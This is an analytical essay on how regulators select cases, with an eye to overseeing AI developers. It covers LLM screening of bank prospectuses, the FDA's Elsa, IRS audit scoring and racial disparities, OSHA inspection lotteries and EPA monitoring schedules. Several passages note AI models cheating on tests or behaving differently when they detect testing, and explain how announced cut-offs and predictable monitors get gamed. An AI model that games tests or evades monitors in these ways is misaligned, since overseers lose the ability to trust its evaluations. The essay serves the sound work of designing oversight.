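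A cut-off saves little work here, since the full list has only about 19 findings per bank, compared with 8 after the cut, and an expert could reasonably check all 19. It would be safer to keep the whole list and rank the findings by how often they recur. Even then, the five runs are not independent because they use the same model, and a clause that the model consistently misreads will be missing from all of them.

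### What two known cases can show about recall

The researchers tested the procedure on two banks whose AT1 bonds later caused legal disputes. Swiss rules require the terms of such bonds to allow losses before the bank receives public support. A 2014 Credit Suisse prospectus limited this to support that improved the bank's capital adequacy or was about to. The model flagged this narrower condition in all five runs. In March 2023 Credit Suisse received emergency liquidity, and the Swiss regulator wiped out AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Bondholders went to court over whether that support met the condition, and the case was still open in August 2026.

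The other test used three bonds from Yes Bank in India. The prospectus for the 2013 bond required shareholders to bear losses before bondholders did. In 2015 India's central bank changed its rules to no longer require this order, and the bank's 2016 and 2017 bonds followed the new rules. When Yes Bank needed rescuing in 2020, the authorities wrote off the two later bonds, worth about $1.1 billion, but not the 2013 one. The model compared the bonds' terms with the 2015 rules. In all five runs, it flagged the 2013 prospectus as contradicting the rules, and it did not report this contradiction for the other two bonds.

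The 2013 prospectus complied with the rules when Yes Bank issued the bond. This contradiction appeared only after the rules changed, so screening the prospectus when the bond was issued would not have revealed it. The case therefore supports using a language model to recheck old documents whenever a rule changes, which supervisors may not have the staff to do by hand.

The model might have recognised these famous disputes from its training. Perez-Cruz and colleagues removed names and dates from the documents, and in a further test they edited one text to match the other. The model stopped reporting a difference whether they changed the prospectus or the rules, so it was not just reciting the known dispute. But memory could still have helped. A model that had learned about the Credit Suisse case might pay special attention to the public-support clause and so correctly report whether the texts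 differ there. A test on obscure bonds would be more convincing.

Two successes can't establish high recall. A procedure that caught half of important differences would catch both of these a quarter of the time. Even if these two were a random sample of important differences, the lower 95% confidence limit on recall would be about 22%.

The model found each difference in five runs, but these count as two successes rather than ten, because rerunning the model on the same document shows only that it gives consistent answers about that document. The two cases were also not a random sample. They became known because the banks got into trouble and the wording ended up in a legal dispute. Similar flaws in the bonds of healthy banks may never be discovered, which is the selective-labels problem again.

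Perez-Cruz and colleagues make no claim about recall. They say authorities would first need documents that experts have assessed independently, to learn how many highly ranked findings matter and how many important differences are missing from the list. This is more practical for prospectuses than for agent transcripts, since experts could read ten prospectuses in full. Someone could also reverse the researchers' editing method by inserting differences into a prospectus that matches the rules and counting how many the model finds. This test would have the same limitation as artificial bad transcripts.

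It is unclear how soon supervisors will use such tools. Prenio, also of the BIS, writes that supervisors have always been interested in software that can process large volumes of narrative reports, but Perez-Cruz and colleagues write that the move from experiments to routine use is incomplete.

An AI overseer could adapt the procedure to compare a developer's Model Report with the EU code of practice. The code leaves more to judgment than capital rules do, so the model would probably flag more ambiguities for experts to settle. A prospectus creates the obligations it describes, but a Model Report describes tests and safeguards that may differ from what the developer did, so a report could match the code perfectly and still be false.

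### Renting a model from a company under supervision

Using an OpenAI model on documents from banks creates no obvious conflict of interest. But if the EU's AI Office used the same model to check OpenAI's Model Report, OpenAI would be supplying both the report and the tool for checking it. AISI is already in a similar position, since it tests OpenAI's models and has used one of them to scan transcripts.

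The FDA's experience shows how quickly an overseer can lose its supplier. Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reports that Amazon hosted it. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The health department soon cut off its staff's direct access to Claude. According to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, a notice on an internal FDA website said that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model. One FDA employee complained that the change would waste 18 months of work, including a year of training reviewers to write prompts.

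A court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA, the agency that buys technology for the federal government, restored its Anthropic services. When the FDA announced Elsa 4.0 in May, it said the tool ran in Google's cloud but did not name the model. Athni reports that the FDA had moved from Claude to Gemini.

A new model can have different strengths and blind spots. Chew and Yang argue that the FDA should rebuild and revalidate the whole system, because its developers had tuned the document search and prompts to Claude. Much of their case is inferred from public reports, but a forced change did cause trouble at the State Department. After the department switched its chatbot to GPT-4.1, the information available ended in May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*. The effect of a switch might be harder to spot in a triage model. If the new model flags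 as many items as the old one but misses more of the bad ones, staff will be just as busy and may not notice.

Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told NOTUS that an agency that stays away from technology companies may miss the best tools, while badly managed partnerships can create serious conflicts of interest. For an AI overseer, the conflict could take several forms:

- The model may judge its own developer's systems leniently, without anyone intending it.
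- The supplier could learn what the overseer looks for if it can see the prompts, and could train its next model accordingly.
- A competitor's confidential filings might pass through the supplier's computers.
- The overseer may hesitate to fine a company that could raise its prices, withdraw the model or change it without notice.
- The supplier could deliberately train the model to overlook certain conduct. This is probably the least likely, since exposure would be disastrous for the company, but it would also be hard to detect.

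Hosting the model on government-controlled computers helps with the second and third. The FDA says that Elsa runs in a secure environment and does not train on what staff enter or what companies submit. In 2025 a reviewer told NOTUS that the agency didn't want Anthropic's engineers to see its files and that Elsa had no access to those files, which made the tool less useful. This arrangement protects secrets but doesn't reduce bias in the model's judgments.

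An overseer could avoid using a developer's model to review that developer's filings. A competitor's model would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but the competitor might gain from a harsh judgment, and its model may share the same blind spots. An open-weight model run on the overseer's own hardware would protect against sudden withdrawal and unannounced changes, but it might be less capable than the best commercial models, and its developer might also be under supervision.

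An overseer should keep its model version fixed and run any replacement alongside it before switching. Suppose the old and new models each flag 575 of the 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example, with 400 flagged by both. Staff who read every flagged transcript would read 750 instead of 575, which takes about 58 extra hours at twenty minutes per transcript. They would learn which bad transcripts only the old model catches and which only the new one does. To find bad transcripts that both models miss, they would still have to read a random sample of the rest.

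Chew and Yang advise companies to ask the FDA which model it uses on their submissions and to request notice if the model changes during a review. An AI overseer could routinely publish this information. Outsiders could then spot an obvious conflict of interest, but developers would also learn which model to practise against, so the overseer would have a reason to keep its prompts and cut-offs private.

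## Tax audits and workplace inspections chosen by score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has scored tax returns by computer since 1969. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, has long picked sites by their injury rates. Both agencies have also chosen some cases at random, which the FDA has not said it does. Researchers can use those random cases to measure what a score misses and how much good an audit or inspection does.

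### How the IRS scores a return

The older IRS score is the Discriminant Index Function (DIF). To build a score of this type, analysts take returns whose errors they already know and find the weights that best separate the returns that needed correcting from the rest. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the return, such as business expenses as a share of sales, and each w is its weight. The IRS keeps the real formula secret.

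Random audits revealed the known errors in score-based selection. The IRS's National Research Program divides taxpayers into groups, picks some from each group at random, and checks their returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports about 13,500 to 15,500 of these audits a year from 2010 to 2014. They made up about 2% of all audits for tax year 2014. The sample includes people whom the score would have passed over, so it avoids the selective-labels problem. But the program is expensive, and it puts many honest people through an unusually thorough audit.

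Some newer models do without audit results. In 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reviewed several of them. As TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) explains, these models are unsupervised, which means that nobody tells them which returns in the training data are bad. One model learns from nearly all of a year's individual returns how the lines relate to each other. It then calculates an expected amount for each line that a taxpayer has filled in:

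anomaly = reported amount − expected amount

A larger difference gives the line a higher risk score. The model works on returns that DIF has already selected and suggests three issues to the examiner, who can ignore them or add others. Employees used to do this screening by hand and reached different results on the same returns. The IRS moved 14 of these employees to auditing and estimates that this could bring in about $26 million a year in extra tax assessments.

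| Model | Returns it covers | Use | Evidence TIGTA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification model | Individual returns selected by DIF | Suggests what to examine | Controlled trial before launch |
| Selection model | Individual returns | Would rank whole returns | Pilot only, with mixed results |
| Line Anomaly Recommender | Corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets | Picks returns for new examiners | Tests on old audits, but no data on its own results |
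| Large Partnership Compliance | The largest partnerships | Finds high-risk returns | 82 audits, still open |

A model that looks for unusual tax returns will flag someone who had an unusual but honest year, and it may miss a common form of cheating. If most people in a trade hide a third of their cash income, the model will learn to treat the lower figure as normal. An AI overseer that searched for unusual transcripts would have the same problem. An odd cluster of transcript lengths showed AISI how often one model refused, but a fault shared by every agent would not stand out like that.

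### Whether the new models beat the old ones

The IRS judges its selection methods partly by the no-change rate, the percentage of audits that end with no change to the return. If every change corrected a real error, the no-change rate would be 100% minus precision. Nearly half of the corporate audits that an older scoring system selected in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 ended without a change.

The no-change rate ignores the size of the errors. In a pilot, the IRS's model for selecting individual returns would have produced more tax per hour of auditing but also more no-change audits, and the IRS had not decided whether to adopt it. Suppose one rule finds errors of $1,000 in seven out of ten audits, and another finds errors of $5,000 in four out of ten. The second brings in $20,000 instead of $7,000, but its no-change rate is 60% instead of 30%, so it puts six honest people through an audit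 instead of three. An AI overseer has more reason to accept false alarms, because reading a harmless transcript doesn't put anyone through an audit.

Some of the changes aren't confirmed errors, either. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that the IRS also records a change when a taxpayer doesn't reply or sends too little evidence. The IRS division that runs these audits uses past results to plan new ones, so it could select people who tend not to reply. IRS officials said the agency's research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. An AI overseer that recorded a developer's failure to reply as a confirmed problem could make the same mistake.

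TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for lacking an adequate process to show whether its new models did better than the old methods. The IRS had tested the new models only before launch. For the corporate model, it used past audit results, which provide little information about errors the old methods missed.

TIGTA recommended using the results of new audits to improve the models. For example, the IRS could stop suggesting issues that rarely lead to a correction. This would reduce wasted work, but it would also make the models depend on selected cases again. TIGTA also suggested studying the issues that examiners added themselves, which is more informative because it can show what the models missed, at least on audited returns.

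The IRS takes two precautions that an AI overseer could copy. It doesn't show the corporate model's scores to the staff who review the returns the model picks, so the scores can't sway their judgment. It has also been reviewing a sample of partnership returns in which its model found no risk, which directly checks whether that model misses risky returns.

### When there are too few auditors to supply the data

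GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 reported in 2022. Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most cases a model gives a risk score or recommendation, and an official decides whether to start an audit or investigation.

Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The team overseeing the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because the agency might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

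Officials also expected that, with fewer audits, they would have too little data on outcomes to train or retrain models. This matters most when the tax law changes, because people may then make mistakes or cheat in ways that older audits don't cover. The anomaly models can learn from new returns without audit results, but the IRS still needs audits to find out whether the flagged anomalies are errors.

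An AI overseer that cut its reviewers because it had a scanner would likewise have fewer labelled transcripts for checking that scanner.

### Race in a system that does not record it

Although the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits, and found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

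To infer race, the researchers calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then estimated the audit rate for Black taxpayers by weighting each return by that probability:

estimated audit rate = Σ(bᵢ × Yᵢ) / Σbᵢ

Here bᵢ is the probability that taxpayer i is Black, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. The rate for other taxpayers uses 1 − bᵢ in place of bᵢ. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a difference of 0.81 percentage points. The method tends to understate the difference, because someone with a 50% probability of being Black counts half towards each group.

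The researchers' other method fits a straight line to the relationship between the probability of being Black and the audit rate, and it gave a difference of 1.34 points. It can overstate the difference if people with names and addresses typical of Black Americans face more audits for another reason, such as low income. The researchers checked both methods against about 2.5 million matched records of North Carolina voters, most of whom had stated their race. Both methods erred in the expected direction, so the true difference probably lies between the two estimates.

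Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers. In the researchers' main breakdown, about a fifth of the disparity came from Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit. Around 70% came from unequal audit rates among claimants, which were about 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for the rest. That share ranged from 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing up the disparity.

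These audits can harm people who have made no mistake. The IRS conducts most of them by mail before it pays the refund, and a claimant who doesn't answer usually loses the credit.

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to compare claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often, so larger errors by Black claimants don't explain the disparity.

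### What the score was predicting

In 2014 the IRS used a program called the Dependent Database to select about three-quarters of its audits of the earned income tax credit (EITC). The program combines fixed rules with risk scores, uses data such as birth and custody records, and selects returns without a human reviewing each choice. It is meant to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to.

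What a score is built to predict can change which of two incorrect tax returns ranks higher for audit. Suppose one person wrongly claims a child and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides business income and underpays by $20,000, including $3,000 in overclaimed credits. A score that predicts overclaimed credits ranks the first person higher, while one that predicts total underreported tax ranks the second higher.

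Elzayn and colleagues simulated audit selection under both targets. They started with nearly 72,000 random audits from five years, kept the returns that claimed the EITC, and selected 1.45% of those under each of four rules. Two rules rank returns by the errors auditors found, which no agency could know in advance, and the other two rank them by a model's predictions.

| Selection rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audit |
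|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | — |
| Known credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Known total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the target reversed the disparity and raised the tax found per audit by about 70% when the model had to rely on predictions. The no-change rate would have barely changed, since about 90% of the selected returns had some underreported tax under either prediction rule.

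The reversal happens because the two targets select returns with different kinds of errors. About 80% of the returns with the largest credit overclaims included a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, compared with 27% of those with the most underreported tax. Hidden business income appeared in 27% of the first group and 86% of the second. The researchers estimate that 26.6% of Black claimants and 16.3% of others had wrongly claimed a dependent. They suggest that family structure and the credit's rules play a part, since a person can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

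The target explains only part of the disparity. Ranking by known credit overclaims would produce a difference of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2 under the actual selection. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. Children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to have birth records with no information about the father, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that the taxpayer was entitled to claim them. FedScoop reports that GAO also found that risk scores in the Dependent Database varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

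The simulations only approximate the IRS's system. The researchers couldn't publish its confidential details, and they didn't model how different audit rules might deter cheating. But their rule for predicting credit overclaims produced nearly the same disparity as the real system, which supports their explanation.

The case for changing the target also depends on the budget. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Switching targets would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3% to 93%, which would raise the average cost per audit from about $33 to $345. If the number of audits stayed the same, the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, as Elzayn and colleagues say. With a fixed budget, however, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits and might well find less tax overall.

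The $23 audits are so cheap partly because some taxpayers never reply. A target can therefore look efficient because it selects people who don't defend themselves. An AI overseer that preferred quick cases might likewise concentrate on small developers with few lawyers, or on minor breaches that are easy to prove.

Congress writes the rules for the credit but doesn't require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other errors. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that outside pressure to reduce overpayments influenced how the IRS set up the algorithms.

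### What the IRS changed

In September 2023 the agency's commissioner wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that internal work had confirmed the general findings (IRS, 2023). The commissioner promised far fewer audits by mail of certain credits, and also promised to publish the results of two pilots. The commissioner said the agency had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and that tests suggested this would improve returns and reduce disparities.

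The first promise had a clear effect. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the division handling most audits of the credit started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

Fewer audits reduce the total burden on Black claimants but don't necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved its EITC audits and chose them the same way, the rates of 3.00% and 1.04% would become 1.50% and 0.52%. The difference would halve, but a Black claimant would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

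The IRS has also been changing how it selects returns for audit. In 2024 it introduced a new scoring model, still within the Dependent Database. One pilot tests a machine-learning model that could replace the database's existing rules. In a second pilot, the IRS looks for false business expenses on returns that claim credits and audits them by mail. If mail audits work for business expenses, the IRS could pursue more of the underreporting identified by Elzayn and colleagues, at a much lower cost.

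As of May 2025, TIGTA had found no results from these efforts and no goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS said it would wait until most audits had closed before estimating the race of the people it had selected. It also said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, but TIGTA couldn't see how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race. Elzayn and colleagues showed that the random audits offer one way to do this. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year. By December 2025, though, it had carried out only two of the 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports, one of which concerned these audits.

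### What an inspection achieves

The IRS learns from an audit what one taxpayer did wrong. A safety regulator also wants to know whether its inspections prevent injuries. This is hard to measure because inspectors usually go to the most dangerous workplaces, so if inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, that may only reflect how they were chosen.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, avoided this problem by studying an OSHA programme that ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces about their injuries and put those with the highest injury rates on a target list. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their list, so they entered the number they could inspect into OSHA's software, which picked that many at random.

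The workplaces on a list all had high injury rates, so those the software did not assign to inspection made a fair comparison group. In an appendix, Johnson and colleagues describe a sample of 16,141 entries on the lists from 2001 to 2010, of which the software had assigned 6,977 to inspection. By the end of the following year, inspectors had visited 73% of the assigned workplaces and 6% of the others. The share of the others visited later rose to 28%, so a simple comparison of the two groups understates the effect of a visit. In an outside review, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, Arnold Ventures raises the same issue but judges the study well conducted.

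On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. This implies that a typical workplace in the study would have had about 27 without an inspection.

OSHA has a major advantage over the IRS because employers report injuries whether or not an inspector visits, so the researchers could see what happened at workplaces OSHA had not inspected. These reports may be incomplete, and an inspection could change how carefully an employer keeps records. But OSHA checks a random sample of reports and fines employers for false ones, and the researchers focused on injuries serious enough to keep people off work, which are harder to hide.

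### Choosing where an inspection helps most

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to study which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. They compared choosing workplaces by the number of serious injuries expected with choosing them by the number an inspection would prevent. If OSHA had inspected the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries, it could have averted up to twice as many as it did. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have averted nearly as many.

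The two targets can differ because a dangerous workplace may be hard to improve. An inspection might prevent one injury at a factory where 40 are expected and four at a factory where 20 are expected. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers' account of their findings in The Regulatory Review, adds that a workplace with a bad record may not be among the most dangerous today. OSHA's lists used injury figures from two years earlier, and some high rates were probably bad luck.

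OSHA also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, not by total injuries. A site with 50 workers and a rate of 12 has about six injuries a year, while one with 1,000 workers and a rate of 4 has about 40. If an inspection prevented 9% of injuries at each site, it would prevent about half an injury a year at the smaller site and 3.6 at the larger. Under the 2008 cut-offs, OSHA would have listed only the smaller site.

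The doubling is an estimate of what OSHA could have achieved, since nobody has tried the new rule. To check that they weren't relying on information OSHA would have lacked, the researchers trained models only on lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to lists from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar to those of models trained on all the years. In that later period, targeting expected injuries, the simpler approach, did no worse than targeting injuries prevented.

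The study mainly measures outcomes at inspected workplaces. Inspections may also prompt other employers to improve safety, and the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* was designed to examine this deterrent effect and the effects of warning letters. According to Claims Journal (2025), OSHA still selects mainly by injury rates, but it may also inspect employers that report unusually low rates or fail to report. An AI overseer that relied on incident reports would have similar reason to look at a large developer that reported none.

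### Rare failures and few developers

For an AI overseer, the OSHA study supports first reviewing the systems where scrutiny can still change something. A developer can act on a worrying transcript from a model it plans to release next month, but a worse transcript from a model it has already withdrawn may matter less. The overseer wouldn't need to predict the effect of every review. For OSHA, choosing inspections by a good forecast of harm captured most of the benefit, though this may not hold for AI.

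Repeating the study with AI developers would be nearly impossible. Suppose an overseer chose by lot which developers to inspect and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall in serious incidents. If incidents happened independently and at the same average rate everywhere, the number of developers needed in each group would be roughly

1,850 / expected incidents per developer

With 27 expected incidents each, as in the workplaces OSHA studied, about 70 per group would be enough in principle, although real workplaces vary more and so require a larger study. With one expected incident each, the overseer would need 1,850 developers per group. Even if inspections halved incidents, it would need almost 50 per group, and only a few companies make the most advanced models.

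An overseer can still use a lottery for smaller decisions. If it receives more public complaints than it can investigate, it could choose by lot among those with similar scores, then see whether people keep reporting the problems it left alone. OSHA adopted its lottery for a similar reason, because its offices couldn't visit every workplace on their lists. But a lottery among high-scoring cases can't show what the score missed. To find that out, the overseer also needs to check low-scoring cases at random, as the IRS does in its random audits.

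Random audits reveal more about tax errors than they would about AI misconduct, because tax errors are common. At least one in seven EITC claimants in the research audits had wrongly claimed a dependent, so 1,000 random audits of claimants would find more than 140 examples. If serious misconduct occurred in one transcript in 1,000, reading 1,000 random transcripts would find about one example. A sample as large as the one Elzayn and colleagues used would contain only about 72, and one person working full time would need around 14 years to read it at twenty minutes per transcript.

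The IRS also carries out so many audits that it can learn a lot from a small percentage of them. Two percent is roughly 15,000 returns. An AI testing team that read 575 transcripts and chose 2% of them at random would have only about 12 random picks. If 20 of its 9,425 unflagged transcripts were bad, as in the earlier example, the team would have less than a 3% chance of finding even one among those 12. A small overseer therefore has to devote a much larger share of its reading to random checks than the IRS does.

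## What regulated parties do when they know how they are selected

Random checks measure what a score misses, and they can also change what people do before anyone examines them. Suppose a firm gains 4 by breaking a rule and pays 100 if the overseer examines it. Its expected profit from the violation is

4 − 100 × p

where p is the chance of an examination. Breaking the rule pays when p is below 4% and loses money when p is above 4%.

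Suppose an overseer supervises 1,000 such firms and can examine 50 of them a year. Each firm knows its own risk score, and the overseer announces how it will choose which firms to examine.

| Announced rule | Chance of examination | Firms that profit by violating |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 highest scores | 100% for 50 firms, 0% for the rest | 950 |
| The 25 highest scores, then 25 by lot | 100% for 25 firms, 2.6% for the rest | 975 |
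| The 10 highest scores, then 40 by lot | 100% for 10 firms, 4.04% for the rest | 0 |
| All 50 by lot | 5% for everyone | 0 |

If firms know the cut-off score, every firm below it can break the rules without being examined. Splitting examinations evenly between score-based and random selection does slightly worse, because 25 random examinations are too few to deter anyone and fewer firms are examined based on their score. This overseer can assign about ten examinations by score before the random ones become too few to deter violations.

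The result depends on the strong assumptions that an examination always detects the violation, that the firm always pays the fine, and that all firms have the same gain and care only about expected profit. If examiners detected only half of violations, the random rate would have to exceed 8%. If gains varied, a 5% lottery would deter only the firms that gained less than 5.

The size of the fine matters as much as the chance of being caught. If the EU's AI Office had a 5% chance of catching a violation and always imposed its maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, the expected fine would be 0.15% of turnover. A company that saved more than that by breaking the rules would still profit, leaving aside damage to its reputation and the risk of having to withdraw the model. A fine also deters only what a company knows about and can control, and a developer may not know that its model cheats on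 tests.

### Changing the score or changing the conduct

The firms in the table can't affect their scores, but real firms often can. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury designs a rule for sorting people. The Contestant learns about the rule and may then spend resources to change the information the rule uses. The Jury wants to sort people by what they were like before any changes.

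For example, suppose an overseer examines every firm that scores below 50 on a 100-point compliance scale. A firm can add a point by polishing its paperwork at a cost of 1, and avoiding an examination is worth 10. Firms with an honest score between 40 and 50 will polish their paperwork to reach 50 and avoid examination. If the overseer expects this, it can raise the cut-off to 60, which is worth reaching only for firms with an honest score of at least 50. The rule then separates the firms correctly again, but firms with an honest score between 50 and 60 must polish their paperwork to show that they were already acceptable.

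All the polishing in this example is gaming, which means changing what the selection rule sees without changing the conduct it is meant to detect. A firm could also raise its score by complying better, which is what the overseer wants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, include both responses and let the decision-maker check people's claims. In their example, an applicant just below a lender's cut-off can earn a credential, inflate their income or misreport their assets. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so a faker who gets caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds. The full price of faking is therefore

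cost of faking + 2 × chance of getting caught

| What the applicant does | Cost | Full price if the lender checks 5% of claims | Full price if the lender checks 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflates income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreports assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant misreports assets when the lender checks few claims but earns the credential when it checks many, even though the scoring rule and the costs are the same. The lender doesn't need to check 40% of claims to get this result. By the same formula, misreporting would cost at least as much as earning the credential if the lender checked 20% of asset claims and 15% of income claims.

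If checks sometimes wrongly accuse honest applicants, checking more often than is needed to deter fakers only produces more false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a firm that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while society does better with more frequent checks and milder penalties.

An AI developer whose safety report is likely to attract questions has a similar choice between fixing the model and rewriting the report. Rewriting will nearly always cost less. Whether the developer fixes the model depends largely on how likely the overseer is to compare the report with the model.

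### Cleaner air on the days when monitors run

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from local monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. Many monitors run only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the calendar before the year begins. By older EPA estimates, a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule, compared with $41,000 if it runs daily.

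*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days near air monitors that ran one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. This difference disappeared after a monitor closed, and Zou found none around sites that measured every day, so the schedule is the likely cause.

The distortion averaged only 1.6%, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit, and it was almost zero when the air had recently been good. It was therefore greatest when the readings were most likely to determine whether a county passed.

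Local governments seem to have played a part. They face penalties if their county fails, and they can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and cut other pollution. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, these warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days. The type of industry mattered too, with large differences more common in counties with many makers of wood products. Their factories run at about 60% of capacity and can probably shift work between days more easily than a coal plant can.

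The air really was cleaner on monitored days, so this isn't strictly gaming. The readings were accurate for those days but misleading about the rest of the year. An AI test has the same weakness if the developer or the model can tell when the model is being tested. Testers would need something like Zou's satellite data, such as a sample of logs from ordinary use, to find out whether the model behaves differently outside tests.

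A random schedule is the obvious remedy, but Zou points out that it would be hard to organise at short notice, because staff have to collect filters from the sites and analyse them in a laboratory. If the EPA instead drew up a secret random calendar in advance, local governments might pass it on to local polluters. More frequent monitoring helped, since the responses were much weaker where monitors ran every third day.

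Even when monitoring is daily, a party that runs its own monitor can avoid recording on days when the results are likely to be bad. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether air monitors tended to stop recording on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% less often on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI overseer that receives transcripts from a developer should therefore check whether the missing runs come from the tests most likely to go badly.

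### Why random inspections did little in Gujarat

The small model at the start suggests that more random inspections should reduce violations. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the effect was slight.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the experiment's design, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections. These plants were due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for a total of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of the 481 plants received the extra visits, but it kept its discretion over its other inspections.

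Doubling the inspection rate only slightly increased compliance. Plants that would have been just above the legal limit moved to just below it, but the worst polluters carried on much as before. The random visits also found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. The regulator had been visiting half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten visits.

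Duflo and colleagues then used the experimental results to build a model of how the regulator and the plants behave. In its simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This comparison relies on the model because the experiment never gave the regulator extra inspections to use as it liked.

The main reason is that the regulator seldom penalised ordinary violations. In *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, the researchers explain that it punished only the worst polluters, sometimes by closing a plant. An average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day. The assumption that a violator always pays the fine was therefore wrong. If f is the chance that an inspected violator pays, the expected profit becomes

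4 − 100 × p × f

Suppose the regulator fines only one in 50 of the ordinary violators it inspects. Then f is 2%, and even a plant that is certain to be inspected expects to pay only 2 for a gain of 4, so no rate of random inspection will deter it. Inspecting an extreme polluter has more effect because it is much more likely to face a penalty and has more pollution to cut.

This is good evidence against relying on a lottery alone, and it applies directly to AI. An overseer that acts only after a catastrophe won't deter moderate violations by reading more random transcripts. OSHA's lottery achieved more, but it drew from workplaces that already had high injury rates. The Gujarat researchers recommend milder, more certain penalties, which would also make random inspections more useful.

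The researchers conclude that the regulator still had poor information for choosing its targets. It had to judge a plant's pollution for the whole year from a few visits of about half an hour each. Discretion also lets officials favour their friends, though this study found that it helped enforcement overall.

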